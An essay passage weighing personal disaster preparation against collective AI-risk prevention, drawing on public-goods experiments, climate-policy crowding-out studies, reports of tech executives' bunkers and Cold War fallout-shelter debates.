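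Returns diminish quickly after that, since a sensible person starts with whatever is cheap and effective. A second mask for the same person adds less than the first, and a third month of food adds less than the first fortnight. A full working week of 40 hours would have to raise the researcher's chance of survival by 0.8 percentage points to justify the time. That exceeds a 35-year-old woman's total ordinary risk of death over five years, so protection against disasters would have to supply much of the gain.

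Norman's rule is to spend perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds on becoming more resilient, then return to helping prevent the bad outcomes. A week seems slightly too long for a full-time safety researcher, but most other people would take it largely from their leisure time, and a fixed limit keeps preparation from becoming a hobby. Norman also favours steps that are cheap, useful in many situations and not dependent on an exact prediction. These tend to be the early steps, which bring the highest returns.

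Levin defends both preparing personally and working on the shared danger. Only one of the guide's eleven suggestions is mainly about avoiding an early death; others include taking the family trip to Italy now, backing up irreplaceable files offline and spending more time with elderly relatives. When a commenter objected that the real problem was who holds power over AI, and doubted that such lists would help much, Levin agreed that governing AGI was extremely important and said it was much more central to Levin's own research, but wrote, "We absolutely need both". It is hard to dispute that society needs both, but that doesn't tell one person how to divide a week.

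Elsewhere in the guide, Levin puts personal safety ahead of reducing a shared danger. Levin says people probably shouldn't cycle through heavy traffic just to reduce their carbon footprint, partly because AGI should provide much better tools for fighting climate change later. This argument has the same structure as the comparison of g with N × d, but it concerns a problem where Levin thinks effort will achieve more a decade from now. It can't simply be applied to AI risk, because prevention has to come before the danger.

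Andrew Critch, founder of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, saw personal savings as a way to start working on prevention. *Taking AI Risk Seriously* (Raemon, 2018), a set of notes on conversations with Critch, records his advice that anyone with three years of comfortable savings should quit their job, study AI full-time, figure out what to do and do it. The same savings protect the household until the person spends them on prevention. Critch thought that even people with no wish to save the world had a selfish reason to understand what was coming.

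The notes warn about distraction, but their examples are a day job and worries about running out of money, not stocking a pantry. Critch believed that serious thinking needs long, uninterrupted stretches, such as a four-hour block rather than scattered half hours. If so, which hours a person loses matters as much as how many. An evening spent ordering supplies takes away little serious thinking, because few people would have done their best thinking then. A building project that interrupts every working day for months takes away more than you would expect from its total hours. Critch also recommended paying for cabs, food delivery and assistants to free up time, and by the same logic a busy researcher should buy a ready-made emergency kit.

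Large projects do badly by any of these measures. If a shelter took 20 working weeks to plan, build and learn to use, it would have to raise the researcher's chance of survival by 16 percentage points to make up for the lost work. The materials for Horn's six-person shelter cost about $46,400, enough to save 11 or 12 lives at $4,000 each. If its owners had a 5% chance of ever needing it, even a perfect shelter would save 0.3 lives on average.

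## Whether private precautions weaken support for collective ones

Personal preparation competes with prevention for time and money, and it may also reduce how much prevention people want. This crowding out can be strategic, when a person who can solve the problem alone calculates that contributing to a collective solution is no longer worthwhile. It can also be psychological, when people who have done something about a danger, or who feel safer, care less about policy without making any such calculation.

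Researchers have tested both routes, though mostly in games played for a few euros or in surveys about climate change.

### A shared danger that nobody can escape alone

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues tested whether a group will reach a shared target when everyone suffers if it fails. They gave six players €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, which had to reach €120 by the end. If it did, the players kept whatever they had not contributed, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, the players had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the version of the game.

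A fair share is €20, which leaves a player with €20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps €40 but may lose it, so it is worth €36 on average when the risk is 10%, €20 when it is 50% and €4 when it is 90%. At 90%, contributing is better for the group, but only about half the groups facing that risk reached the target in a later study that repeated the same version, *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*.

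Players in this game could not buy private protection, so collective prevention can evidently fail even when people have no private option. A critic who blames preppers for such failures has to show that having a private option makes failure more likely.

### What a private option does to a group

Gross and De Dreu (2019), in *Individual solutions to shared problems create a modern tragedy of the commons*, added the option of private protection. They describe a village facing a flood, where the residents can build one dam together or each build a dam around their own house. In the laboratory, 160 people played in groups of four. Each received 100 points over ten rounds and could put them into a shared pool or a private pool, or keep them. A shared pool of 160 points, or 40 per person, protected everyone in the group. A private pool protected only its owner and required 80, 70, 60, 50 or 40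 points, depending on the block of the experiment. Anyone left without protection lost all the points they had kept.

When private protection cost 80 points, twice a fair share of the shared solution, 80% of the players solved the problem together. When it cost 40, 99% solved it alone, but four private dams then cost no more than one shared dam, so acting alone did not cost the group more. Most of the waste came at the prices in between, where the shared solution was cheaper but some members paid into one pool and others into another. On average, groups switched to the shared solution only when private protection cost about 70% more than a fair share of it. Over all five prices, a group could have saved an average of 45 points by cooperating.

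Players who bought private protection were not especially selfish. After the game, Gross and De Dreu measured how much each player would give up to help a stranger. More generous players put somewhat more into the shared pool and kept less for themselves, but generosity did not correlate with how much they spent on private protection. When the price of private protection fell, players who had put too little into the shared pool were no quicker to switch to it than players who had paid their share. Some people may choose private protection because they prefer not to depend on others.

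In a second experiment, players could fine one another after each round. Each fine took one point from the player who imposed it and three from the player who received it. More groups then solved the problem together. But the most generous contributors mainly fined players who had chosen private solutions, those players fined them back, and the groups ended up poorer overall. Trying to shame preppers into cooperating would probably lead some of them to retaliate as well.

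The 2019 experiments always offered a private option, so they can't show how the same groups would have done without one. *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality* (Gross, Veistola and colleagues, 2020) made that comparison with 50 groups of four. The shared solution cost 180 units a round. In one block of ten rounds, no private protection was available, and on average 78% of groups protected themselves together. In the other blocks, private protection cost 75, 65, 55 or 45 units, and shared solutions became rarer as that price fell. At 45 units, none of the groups whose members had equal wealth produced a shared solution, and 93% of their members bought private protection.

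That is good evidence for the strategic route, since the same people cooperated less when they had an alternative. As in the earlier experiment, though, cooperation collapsed completely at a price where the collapse did little harm, because 45 units is exactly a quarter of 180.

### One round with numbers

The harm is easiest to see in groups with unequal wealth, where two members received 120 units each round and two received 60. Suppose private protection costs 65 units, so the poorer members cannot afford it. The table shows what each person keeps under some possible plans.

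| What the members do | First rich member | Second rich member | Each poor member | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays half of their units into the shared pool | 60 | 60 | 30 | 180 |
| The first rich member goes alone; the second pays 100 into the pool and the poor members pay 40 each | 55 | 20 | 20 | 115 |
| Both rich members go alone, and the poor members cannot fill the pool | 55 | 55 | 0 | 110 |
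| Nobody reaches either target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rich members each give up only 5 units by protecting themselves alone instead of paying half, but the group loses 70. If one rich member leaves and the other three still fill the pool, the group is hardly better off than if it had failed, because it has paid for that member's protection twice.

A rich member who pays 60 units into the pool is left with 60 if the others pay enough and nothing if they don't, while going alone leaves 55 for certain. If money is all that matters, contributing is better only when the chance that the others will pay enough is above 92% (55 divided by 60). Groups without a private option succeeded 78% of the time, and at those odds contributing leaves an average of about 47 units. A rich member could therefore go alone because of a little doubt about the other three, without being greedy.

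The poorer members put the largest share of their resources into the shared pool and were the most likely to end a round with nothing. How they fared depended heavily on whom they were grouped with, because rich members who showed more concern for others in a separate test contributed more. In this experiment, unlike the one in 2019, a lack of concern for others helped explain who went alone. The difference makes sense if leaving a group of equals mostly costs them some money, while leaving people who can't follow puts them in danger.

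Gross and colleagues also found signs that rich members used the private option as a threat. They withdrew from the shared pool when the poorer members gave less, and the poorer members responded by giving more. When the groups voted on whether to let an outsider decide for everyone, 51% of the poorer members and 37% of the richer ones voted yes. The outsiders, who were recruited separately, tended to choose shared solutions, and their choices would have narrowed the gap in wealth.

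### The same game in 34 countries

All of this evidence came from Dutch university participants. *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations* (Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar game with 7,504 people, nearly all students, in 1,876 groups of four. Two members of each group started with 120 units and two with 80. Private protection cost 60 units and the shared solution cost 160, and the players had ten rounds to reach either.

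A group of four that relied only on the shared solution would finish with 240 units, while a group whose members all bought private protection instead would finish with 160. The average group finished with 86, just over half of what its members would have had if they had never tried to cooperate. Only 15 groups reached 240. About 61% of groups completed the shared solution, but in four out of five of those, at least one member had also bought private protection, so the group spent more than it needed to.

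Groups in which only some members bought private protection did worst. Estimated group wealth was 167 units when nobody bought it, 54 when three of the four members did and 76 when all four did. The one member still cooperating may pay into a pool that will never fill. If this carries over to real dangers, a society where most people prepare privately and a minority still counts on a joint effort could be worse off than one where everybody prepares privately.

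In every country the rich bought private protection more often than the poor, 62% against 32% overall. Among the poor, 15.7% ended with neither private nor shared protection, compared with 6.4% of the rich. The poor also paid a larger fraction of their wealth into the shared pool, 39.8% against 31.3%. The shared solution cost 40% of the group's total wealth, so the poor paid almost exactly their proportional share, about 32 units each. The rich paid about 38 units each, more than the poor but 10 short of their proportional share of 48. It made no difference whether players had earned their wealth in an arithmetic test or won it in a lottery.

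The rich might have held back even without a private option. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* reports disproportionate contributions by the poor in a game with the same kind of shared target but no private option. Every group that Malthouse and colleagues studied had a private option, so their experiment shows how widespread the pattern is but not how much of it the option caused. The smaller Dutch comparison is still the better evidence of the option's effect.

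Some groups did well despite the temptation. A group's odds of completing the shared pool were 11% higher for each extra unit it contributed in the first round, and 56% higher for each additional member who matched what the others were giving. These are correlations, and generous groups may start early and finish well for other reasons. Still, they suggest that someone who stores food can do much to reassure others by also contributing early and visibly.

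In *Voluntary restrictions on self-reliance increase cooperation and mitigate wealth inequality*, Gross and Böhm (2020) let groups vote on whether to abolish private solutions, and the groups overwhelmingly chose to do so. Cooperation then rose and inequality fell, particularly where members differed in their ability to protect themselves. Support for abolition declined as private protection became cheaper. Such a vote works in a laboratory, where private protection affects only participants' points. Nobody is likely to vote for a ban on respirators, and a ban would cause deaths in an epidemic.

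### Why the calculation is weaker for AI

In the games, private protection removes the whole danger for the person who buys it. Personal preparation against AI disasters removes far less of it, because supplies and shelter help only in survivable disruptions. A person who understands this has nearly as much reason to want prevention as they did before preparing.

In the earlier example, disruption had a 25% chance, and preparation lowered the risk of dying in it from 3% to 2%. If there is also a 5% chance (an invented figure) that AI kills everyone, an unprepared person faces a total risk of death of 5.75% and a prepared person faces 5.5%. Preparation therefore reduces a person's selfish interest in preventing both disasters by about 4%, which is too little to change many votes.

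The result is different for a single disaster that private protection works well against. If a respirator lowered someone's chance of dying in a severe epidemic from 4% to 1%, it would remove three-quarters of their selfish interest in preventing epidemics. A respirator owner might therefore lose interest in controls on dangerous pathogens while still wanting controls on AI. This is a problem for defenders of preparation, because such masks are also among the items with the best case for saving lives.

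In a group of four, one member's contribution often decides whether the group succeeds. Among eight billion people it hardly ever does, so a purely selfish person has no reason to volunteer for AI safety, whether or not they have bought a mask. People who do volunteer presumably care about others or about doing their part, and stocking a pantry doesn't weaken either motive. A few people, such as the head of an AI company or a senior politician, do make decisions that affect the danger, and it would matter a great deal if one of them believed that private precautions would save them.

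Unlike citizens, players in the games can also withdraw their money whenever they like. Matthew Warren, writing for the British Psychological Society about the 2020 experiment, noted that people have to fund many public services through taxes even if they use private alternatives. The same would be true of a tax-funded AI regulator. Private preparation would reduce its budget only if people who had prepared stopped voting for it or asking their representatives to support it. Experiments on attitudes to policy are therefore probably more relevant to AI than experiments on contributions.

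### Feeling that enough has been done

In *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy when sufficient progress is perceived* (2017), Seth Werfel found psychological crowding out in Japan. Werfel surveyed thousands of people after the Fukushima nuclear disaster, when many households had been saving electricity. Respondents randomly chosen to first report their own energy-saving steps were less likely than the others to support a higher carbon tax, and the drop was larger among those who had taken more steps. Werfel's evidence suggested that reporting the steps made people rate individual action as more important relative to regulation and see energy and the environment as less pressing issues.

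Everybody in the survey had already saved whatever energy they were going to save, so the experiment tested the effect of thinking about one's own efforts, not of making them. Saving electricity also contributes a little to solving the shared problem, so it can create an impression of progress. Storing water does nothing to make AI safer, and it is hard to see how anyone could mistake it for progress. Werfel's mechanism fits actions such as signing a petition about AI better than it fits personal preparation.

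In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein describe six experiments, one of them with people involved in making policy. Participants supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose a "green default", which enrols households in renewable electricity unless they opt out. The default seemed to give them false hope of dealing with climate change at little cost. Support for the tax recovered when the researchers disclosed how little the default would achieve and made the tax seem less expensive, and people still liked the default.

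This suggests that anyone who writes a guide to preparation could say what the steps cannot do, as Norman does with bunkers. If false hope is the problem, this should remove much of it. A private option that doesn't work can still crowd out collective effort, but only among people who think it works, so an advertisement that offers a bunker as protection against whatever is coming would be more likely to do damage than a candid guide.

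Climate adaptation is a closer parallel to storing food than electricity saving or a green default. Sea walls and drought-resistant crops limit the damage from a changing climate without slowing the change, and some campaigners feared for years that talking about them would weaken support for cutting emissions. Carrico and colleagues tested that fear in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* (2015) and found little support for it. One possible explanation is that detailed plans for coping with a danger make it seem more real. A household that works out how much water it needs for a two-week outage may likewise take the cause of the outage more seriously. But Carrico's participants only read about adaptation and had not become any safer, so the result may not apply to people who have actually protected themselves.

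The wider research on behavioural spillover, the effect of one action on the same person's later actions, gives little support to either side. In *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (2019), Maki and colleagues pooled studies in which an intervention encouraged one environmentally friendly action and researchers then measured others. People's intentions to do more rose slightly, but the effects on their behaviour and their support for policy were close to zero and, if anything, slightly negative.

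An average effect near zero can result from larger effects in opposite directions, as the contrast between Werfel and Carrico suggests. Still, it is evidence against a general rule that private action reduces support for public action, and equally against the hope that people who buy a mask will go on to campaign for biosecurity. The gap between intentions and behaviour is also a reason to give less weight to preppers' statements that preparing has made them more eager to help.

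### Attention to AI risk

The closest evidence on AI concerns a different kind of distraction, in which talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI was already doing harm. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public assesses risk, examines that demand at length. Like the complaint about preppers, the demand assumes that people have a limited amount of concern, so worrying about one thing leaves less for another.

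*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested for such distraction among 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group saw none. In the first experiment, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second, they rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter. In the third, they rated all three.

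Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, however, participants who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference was borderline significant after correction for multiple tests, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. In all groups, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

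So concern about one AI danger does not seem to reduce concern about another, at least during a short survey. This removes one reason to expect a stockpiling guide to distract its readers from AI policy. But both kinds of headline in Hoes and Gilardi's study described shared dangers, and neither gave readers a way to feel personally safe. The study therefore did not test the objection to preparation, which is that it reduces alarm.

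No experiment published by December 2026 seems to have tested whether private protection against AI disasters changes support for preventing them, though one would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to receive either a respirator and two weeks of supplies or nothing. A month later, they could offer everyone the chance to donate part of a payment to AI safety or write to a representative about regulation. A third group could receive the same supplies with a plain statement of the disasters they would not help with, to test whether candour makes the difference it made for the carbon tax. The study would need about 1,600 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. At Norman's price of £20 to £40 for a respirator, the masks alone would cost £64,000 to £128,000 for the two supplied groups, which may be why no one seems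 to have run one.

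## Private shelters and the people who can afford them

Some of the few people who decide how fast AI companies build more powerful systems are rich enough to own a shelter. Critics think private shelters do the most harm when these people own them, because someone who expects to survive a disaster may take more risks with the technology that could cause it. An experiment on volunteers could show whether having a respirator changes an ordinary person's politics, but it would reveal little about these decision-makers. Journalists have written much more about what they own than about whether it affects their decisions.

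### What they have built and what they have said

In 2016 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and co-chaired OpenAI, told the New Yorker that he prepared for survival. The Atlantic's *It's a Weird Time to Be a Doomsday Prepper* repeats his list: guns, gold, potassium iodide (which protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine), antibiotics, batteries, water, Israeli army gas masks and land he could fly to in Big Sur, on the Californian coast. He was preparing for a super-contagious virus, nuclear war and an AI that attacks people.

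Altman soon played this down, telling Business Insider by email that such things appealed to "little boy survival fantasies" and that he did it for fun and never expected to use any of it. Several years later, when he was running OpenAI, he told a Wall Street Journal conference that he had "structures" but not a bunker. Business Insider also reported his view that none of this would help if AGI went wrong. He then described heavily reinforced concrete basements on a comedian's podcast but again declined to call them a bunker, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI CEO reveals his safety plan amid 'people dropping bombs again'*. The trailer for *Artificial*, a film about OpenAI, shows him in an underground shelter with weapons behind glass, but NDTV's *Artificial Shows Sam Altman With Guns. What Are Tech Bros Hiding?* notes that there is no credible public evidence that he owns such a place.

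The best-known remark about AI and bunkers comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI. In the summer of 2023 he told colleagues, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI", and said that entering it would be optional. The journalist Karen Hao reported this in her book *Empire of AI*, based on accounts from people who were present. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* links to an extract in which two more sources confirm that he often mentioned a bunker. He very probably made the remark, but what he meant is less certain. According to Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, he thought governments everywhere would want the technology badly enough to put its inventors in danger. On that account, the shelter was meant to protect scientists from other people, not from the AI. BBC's *Tech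 billionaires seem to be doom prepping. Should we all be worried?* adds that nobody knows whom he meant by "we". Neither Sutskever nor OpenAI answered Fortune's questions, and none of these reports suggests that anyone began building a bunker.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, built an underground structure on his 1,400-acre estate on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. *Mark Zuckerberg insists the 5,000-square-foot underground structure in his secret Hawaii compound* (Smith, 2024) summarizes a Wired investigation that described a shelter of more than 5,000 square feet (about 465 square metres) with its own energy and food supplies, an escape hatch and what appeared to be a blast-resistant door. Wired put the cost of the whole compound at about $270 million. Anonymous workers guessed that the project was a "postapocalyptic bunker" or even an underground city. They had signed non-disclosure agreements,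 and the separate crews were not allowed to talk to one another.

Zuckerberg told Bloomberg in December 2024 that the underground space on his Kauai estate was "just like a little shelter" and like a basement. In a longer quotation that SarkariForms reproduces, he also called it a hurricane shelter and said people had blown it out of proportion. Kauai does get hurricanes, and one wrecked much of the island in 1992. But the shelter is not little, since it is twice the size of an average American house and has its own food and power. It would be useful in many disasters, but nothing public connects it with AI, and the BBC reports that work on the estate may have begun as early as 2014. The BBC also describes a second underground space, in Palo Alto, which the building permits call basements and some neighbours call a bunker.

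Little evidence supports claims about how common these shelters are. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, guessed in 2017 that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some "apocalypse insurance". Exame's *Como os bilionários da tecnologia estão se preparando para o fim* (2026) explains that he counted everything from an elaborate bunker to a discreet property abroad, so a holiday home in New Zealand would qualify. Peter Thiel, another investor, took New Zealand citizenship in 2011, but in 2022 the authorities refused him permission to build a partly buried lodge there because it would have spoiled a protected landscape. Smith describes the stories about shelters beneath each of Bill Gates's houses as rumours.

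Fear of AI does not seem to have sold many bunkers. Ron Hubbard, a Texan bunker manufacturer, told The Atlantic in 2023 that he didn't think any of his customers had mentioned it. They worried about nuclear weapons, meteors and the Yellowstone volcano. Dupré, in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, presents Altman's guns and gold as resources for an "AI-inflicted armageddon". The article leaves out the other two dangers Altman listed in 2016 and his later statement that such things would be no use.

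### Rushkoff's critique and Levchin's question

Douglas Rushkoff, a media theorist, has made the fullest case against private escape. In *How tech's richest plan to save themselves after the apocalypse*, Rushkoff (2018) describes being paid a large fee to speak about the future of technology. His audience turned out to be five very rich men from the hedge fund business. They asked whether New Zealand or Alaska would suffer less from climate change. Then the head of a brokerage, who had nearly finished his own bunker system, asked how he could keep control of his guards after "the Event", the group's term for whatever causes society to collapse, when money would be worthless. The men considered locking up the food with combinations only they knew, making the guards wear disciplinary collars, or replacing the guards with robots.

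RTÉ notes that Rushkoff never names the men, so nobody can check the story. Still, their worry about the guards was sensible. A former bodyguard told the BBC's reporter that, if disaster came, his team would first get rid of the billionaire and then take the bunker. In the original version of his essay, Rushkoff says he amused the five men by advising them to start treating their guards like family immediately, and to extend the same treatment to the rest of their business, which would also make the Event less likely.

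That advice contains his main argument, that people who plan to escape stop asking how their own businesses contribute to the danger. They ignore the poverty and pollution they cause, so the damage grows and escape looks more necessary.

Rushkoff's evidence for the cycle is thin, though. His five investors had made their money in finance and did not build AI, and he never shows that any of them behaved worse after buying a bunker. He also told The Atlantic that he doubted many very rich preppers were really preparing for the end of the world, and that the apocalypse was "just the excuse to build these things". This conflicts with his argument, because people who treat a bunker as an expensive toy are not relying on it, so it gives them no reason to care less about disasters.

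Evan Osnos's January 2017 New Yorker article on wealthy survivalists describes Steve Huffman, the head of Reddit, who had laser surgery so that he would not depend on glasses in a collapse. Max Levchin, a co-founder of PayPal, objected from inside the industry, telling Osnos that he disliked the sense in Silicon Valley that its leaders deserve to escape even when the failure is their own. On Fresh Air's *Why Some Silicon Valley Tech Executives Are Bunkering Down For Doomsday*, Osnos said that when people talk about their plans, Levchin asks how much they have given to their local homeless shelter.

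Many wealthy people preparing private shelters expected AI to destroy jobs and the unemployed to turn on those responsible, a prospect Levchin summed up as "the pitchforks". Money can help address the causes of that anger, through homeless shelters or taxes, or it can buy a walled estate. Stewart Brand, who founded the *Whole Earth Catalog* and had tried survivalism in the 1970s, gave Osnos a different reason for doubt. He had grown more impressed by how well societies recover from shocks, and he thought the likelier and harder problem was that life would go on and somebody would have to look after the people in need.

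### Would a shelter make an executive reckless?

Suppose the head of an AI company can release a system six months early, but doing so adds two percentage points to the chance of a disruption that kills 1% of people. With these invented figures, the early release would kill about 1.6 million people on average (8.2 billion × 0.02 × 0.01), but it would raise the executive's own risk of death by only one in 5,000. American regulators value a life at $10 million, which makes avoiding that risk worth $2,000. An executive who valued their own life a thousand times more highly would value avoiding it at $2 million, which is very little compared with the profit from a six-month lead.

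A perfect shelter would remove only this $2 million consideration, so it would hardly change the decision. Even without a shelter, fear for their own safety gives executives little reason to hold back, and those who do must be thinking of other people, their reputation or the law. The personal risk from extinction is much larger, but a shelter would not protect against it, as Altman himself has said. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned for decades that superintelligence would kill everyone, told The Atlantic that nobody he considered knowledgeable about AI was preparing in this way.

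The threat of an angry crowd is an exception. The crowd would single out the rich, so the executive's risk would be well above average, and guards and a remote estate might remove most of it. Someone who can leave has less reason to support the taxes and benefits that would keep the crowd from forming. The critics have a strong point here, but it is more about wealth than shelters, since a billionaire is safe from mass unemployment even without a shelter.

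Defenders say that a shelter is cheap insurance for wealthy owners, and relative to their means it is. Zuckerberg was worth roughly $200 billion at the end of 2024, so the whole $270 million Kauai compound cost him about 0.14% of his wealth. For a household with $200,000, the same share would be $270, about the price of some masks and two weeks' food. By this measure, his spending is no more disproportionate than the household's. Levchin, however, asks about the absolute sum, and $270 million would save 67,500 lives at $4,000 each. Most of the money presumably went on houses and land, so this is an objection to luxury in general, of which the shelter is a small part.

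They can also afford to do both, and some have promised to. Zuckerberg and his wife said in 2015 that they would give away 99% of their Facebook shares, and Altman has pledged to give away most of his fortune. But the decisions the head of an AI company makes matter more than his donations. Exame reports that in September 2026 Altman and Elon Musk publicly backed a call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for AI companies to slow work on their most advanced models. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports Altman's view that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. These statements will have to be judged by whether the companies actually slow down, but they do show that people who own reinforced basements can also call publicly for restraint.

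One reply is that fear may make powerful people more careful. Sutskever fits this fairly well. Within months of talking about a bunker, he told board members that Altman should not control AGI and helped remove him, though Altman returned within a week. Sutskever then left and founded another company to build superintelligence. But Altman kept supplies against a hostile AI in 2016, signed a warning about extinction in 2023, and led one of the fastest development programmes in the world throughout. Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in 2026, said publicly that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that the two companies were racing ahead anyway. People at each company can fear the technology and still think it would be worse for a rival to build it first.

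*I miliardari della tecnologia costruiscono bunker, per paura delle loro stesse creazioni* (Abgottspon, 2026) reports that Rushkoff has asked whether a society should let people with such dark expectations lead it. But a leader who saw no danger would be worse. Their expectations are a reason to put their decisions under outside control, whether or not they have shelters.

### Kennedy's shelters and the neighbour at the door

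Quartz noticed an irony in Osnos's article. In 1999, when many people feared that computers would fail at the turn of the millennium, the technology elite reassured everyone else. Earlier still, the President himself was telling people to prepare. The Cold War quarrel over fallout shelters involved whole populations and is the longest record of the dispute about private survival and shared danger.

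On 25 July 1961, during a confrontation with the Soviet Union over Berlin, John F. Kennedy asked Congress on television for $207 million for civil defence. Most of the money was for finding and stocking shelter space in existing buildings, but Kennedy also promised to tell every citizen what they could do to protect their family. In September, *Life* magazine printed a letter from him urging readers to consider the magazine's plans for home shelters, beneath a claim that 97 out of 100 people could survive. Kennedy had already described civil defence as insurance, the word Hoffman used 56 years later.

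A family with a shelter has to decide whether to let the neighbours in. That August, *Time* quoted a man in a Chicago suburb who planned to mount a machine gun at his hatch. L. C. McHugh, a Jesuit priest who had taught ethics, addressed the problem in "Ethics at the Shelter Doorway", which the Catholic magazine *America* published on 30 September. He began with the right of self-defence, which permits force against an unjust attack when nothing milder will work. He argued that the family has first claim on its shelter, because overfilling it out of kindness could kill everyone inside. In his view, neighbours who try to break in once it is full are attackers, and the owner may use any effective means to repel them. He accepted that a person might give up their own place as an act of heroic charity, but said nobody had a duty to do so.

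Angus Dun, the Episcopal bishop of Washington, replied that no Christian conscience could accept a policy of saving your own skin whatever happened to your neighbour. The two men were partly addressing different questions, since McHugh had asked what a person may do once the sirens have sounded and there are too few places, while Dun was attacking the policy that would cause the shortage. One can accept that a full shelter must close its door and still think a government should not ask each household to build its own.

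The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, then Kennedy's ambassador to India, made a political version of Dun's point. After reading a draft of the government's shelter pamphlet, he told Kennedy that it was a design for saving Republicans and sacrificing Democrats, because its advice suited people with a house and garden and offered almost nothing to those in city apartments. By the end of the year, the administration had shifted its focus to community shelters. Congress then refused most of the money to build them, and officials mainly put up signs and stored biscuits in the basements of existing buildings.

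Few households ever built a private fallout shelter. In *One Nation Underground* (2001), the historian Kenneth Rose puts the number at no more than about 200,000 by 1965, or roughly one for every 300 households. Fallout shelter signs became commonplace in the 1950s and 60s, but the shelters themselves did not, contrary to Business Insider's account.

### The physicians' case against evacuation

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration planned to move about 150 million people from cities and other likely targets to small towns over several days if war seemed near. T. K. Jones, a Pentagon official, told the journalist Robert Scheer that people could survive by digging a hole, covering it with doors and piling earth on top, and that everybody would make it if there were enough shovels.

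Physicians for Social Responsibility, a group of doctors who campaigned against nuclear weapons, argued that the plan was worse than useless. They first pointed out that a single large bomb over a city would leave tens of thousands of people with severe burns, while the whole country had specialized beds for perhaps 2,000. Evacuees who escaped the blast would arrive in towns without the food, clean water or doctors to keep them alive. *The Counterfeit Ark* (1984), a book the group sponsored, examined the plan stage by stage and found that it failed at almost every one.

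The doctors also raised political objections. Officials might take greater risks in a crisis if they believed that most people would survive, and fewer people would demand disarmament if the public believed it too. Soviet leaders could also mistake an evacuation of the cities for preparation for an attack, which could provoke the very war whose harm it was meant to reduce. Supporters of evacuation answered that even an imperfect one might save tens of millions of lives, that the Soviet Union had its own plan, and that no sane leader would start a nuclear war just because some of the population might survive.

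The supporters were probably right about sane leaders, but the doctors' argument didn't depend on anyone wanting a war. It required only that a president push a little harder during a confrontation because the worst outcome looked a little less bad. Nobody can observe that directly, and it remains the weakest part of their case. The medical argument was much stronger and did more to defeat the plan. Many cities and counties refused to take part, and the federal government abandoned the plan in the middle of the decade.

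### Switzerland's places for everyone

Switzerland built a national shelter system, which Kennedy had not done. A 1963 law, which aimed to provide a place for every resident, required anyone building a new house to include a shelter or pay towards a public one. The country now has about 370,000 shelters with roughly nine million places, or about one per person. People normally use them to store things such as wine and skis. In a crisis, local authorities would assign places, and tenants have the same claim to one as landlords.

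This arrangement largely removes McHugh's problem, because the neighbours have places too, and it largely removes Galbraith's as well. The owners pay for much of it, as American householders would have done, but the law requires all of them to pay, and nobody gains by leaving the others behind. The arrangement resembles the shared pool in the laboratory games more than the private one, even though most of the shelters are in private cellars.

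The shelters do not make nuclear war less likely, but a small neutral country could not have done much about that, so its spending on them is easier to defend than the same spending by a state with thousands of warheads. Shelter spending by the makers of AI is harder to defend for the same reason, since they, like the state with the warheads, can do something about the risk itself.

### Did shelters weaken the demand for disarmament?

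Protest grew when governments promoted protection hardest, the opposite of what we would expect if protection made people complacent. In *Bracing for Armageddon* (2006), the historian Dee Garrison describes the protests against New York's yearly air-raid drill, in which everyone had to take cover. A couple of dozen people refused in 1955 and about 2,500 in 1961, after which the government held no more of these drills. In November 1961, a few weeks after McHugh's article, tens of thousands of women in some 60 cities joined a strike for peace. The largest American demonstration against nuclear weapons took place in New York in June 1982, while the evacuation plan was in the news.

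The British government's booklet on surviving a nuclear attack, *Protect and Survive* (1980), ended up helping its opponents. The historian E. P. Thompson answered it with a pamphlet, *Protest and Survive*, and membership of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament rose from a few thousand to around 100,000 within five years. The booklet's advice about whitewashing windows and sheltering under a door seems to have made nuclear war easier to imagine without making people feel safe.

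Interest in disarmament also persisted in countries with real shelters. Sweden built shelter places for about seven million people, gave up its nuclear weapons programme in the 1960s, and was among the world's most persistent advocates of disarmament. In Switzerland, most residents had a place in an underground shelter by 1989, but 36% of voters still voted to abolish the army.

This doesn't prove that shelters had no effect on protest. Events such as the Berlin crisis and the arrival of new missiles in Europe led governments to promote civil defence but also brought people into the streets, and the protests might have been even larger without civil defence. In the United States and Britain, hardly anyone had a shelter they could trust, so the evidence from those countries is mostly about the effect of being told to prepare. Sweden and Switzerland provide better evidence about people who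 were protected, but neither had a nuclear arsenal that its citizens could campaign to abolish.

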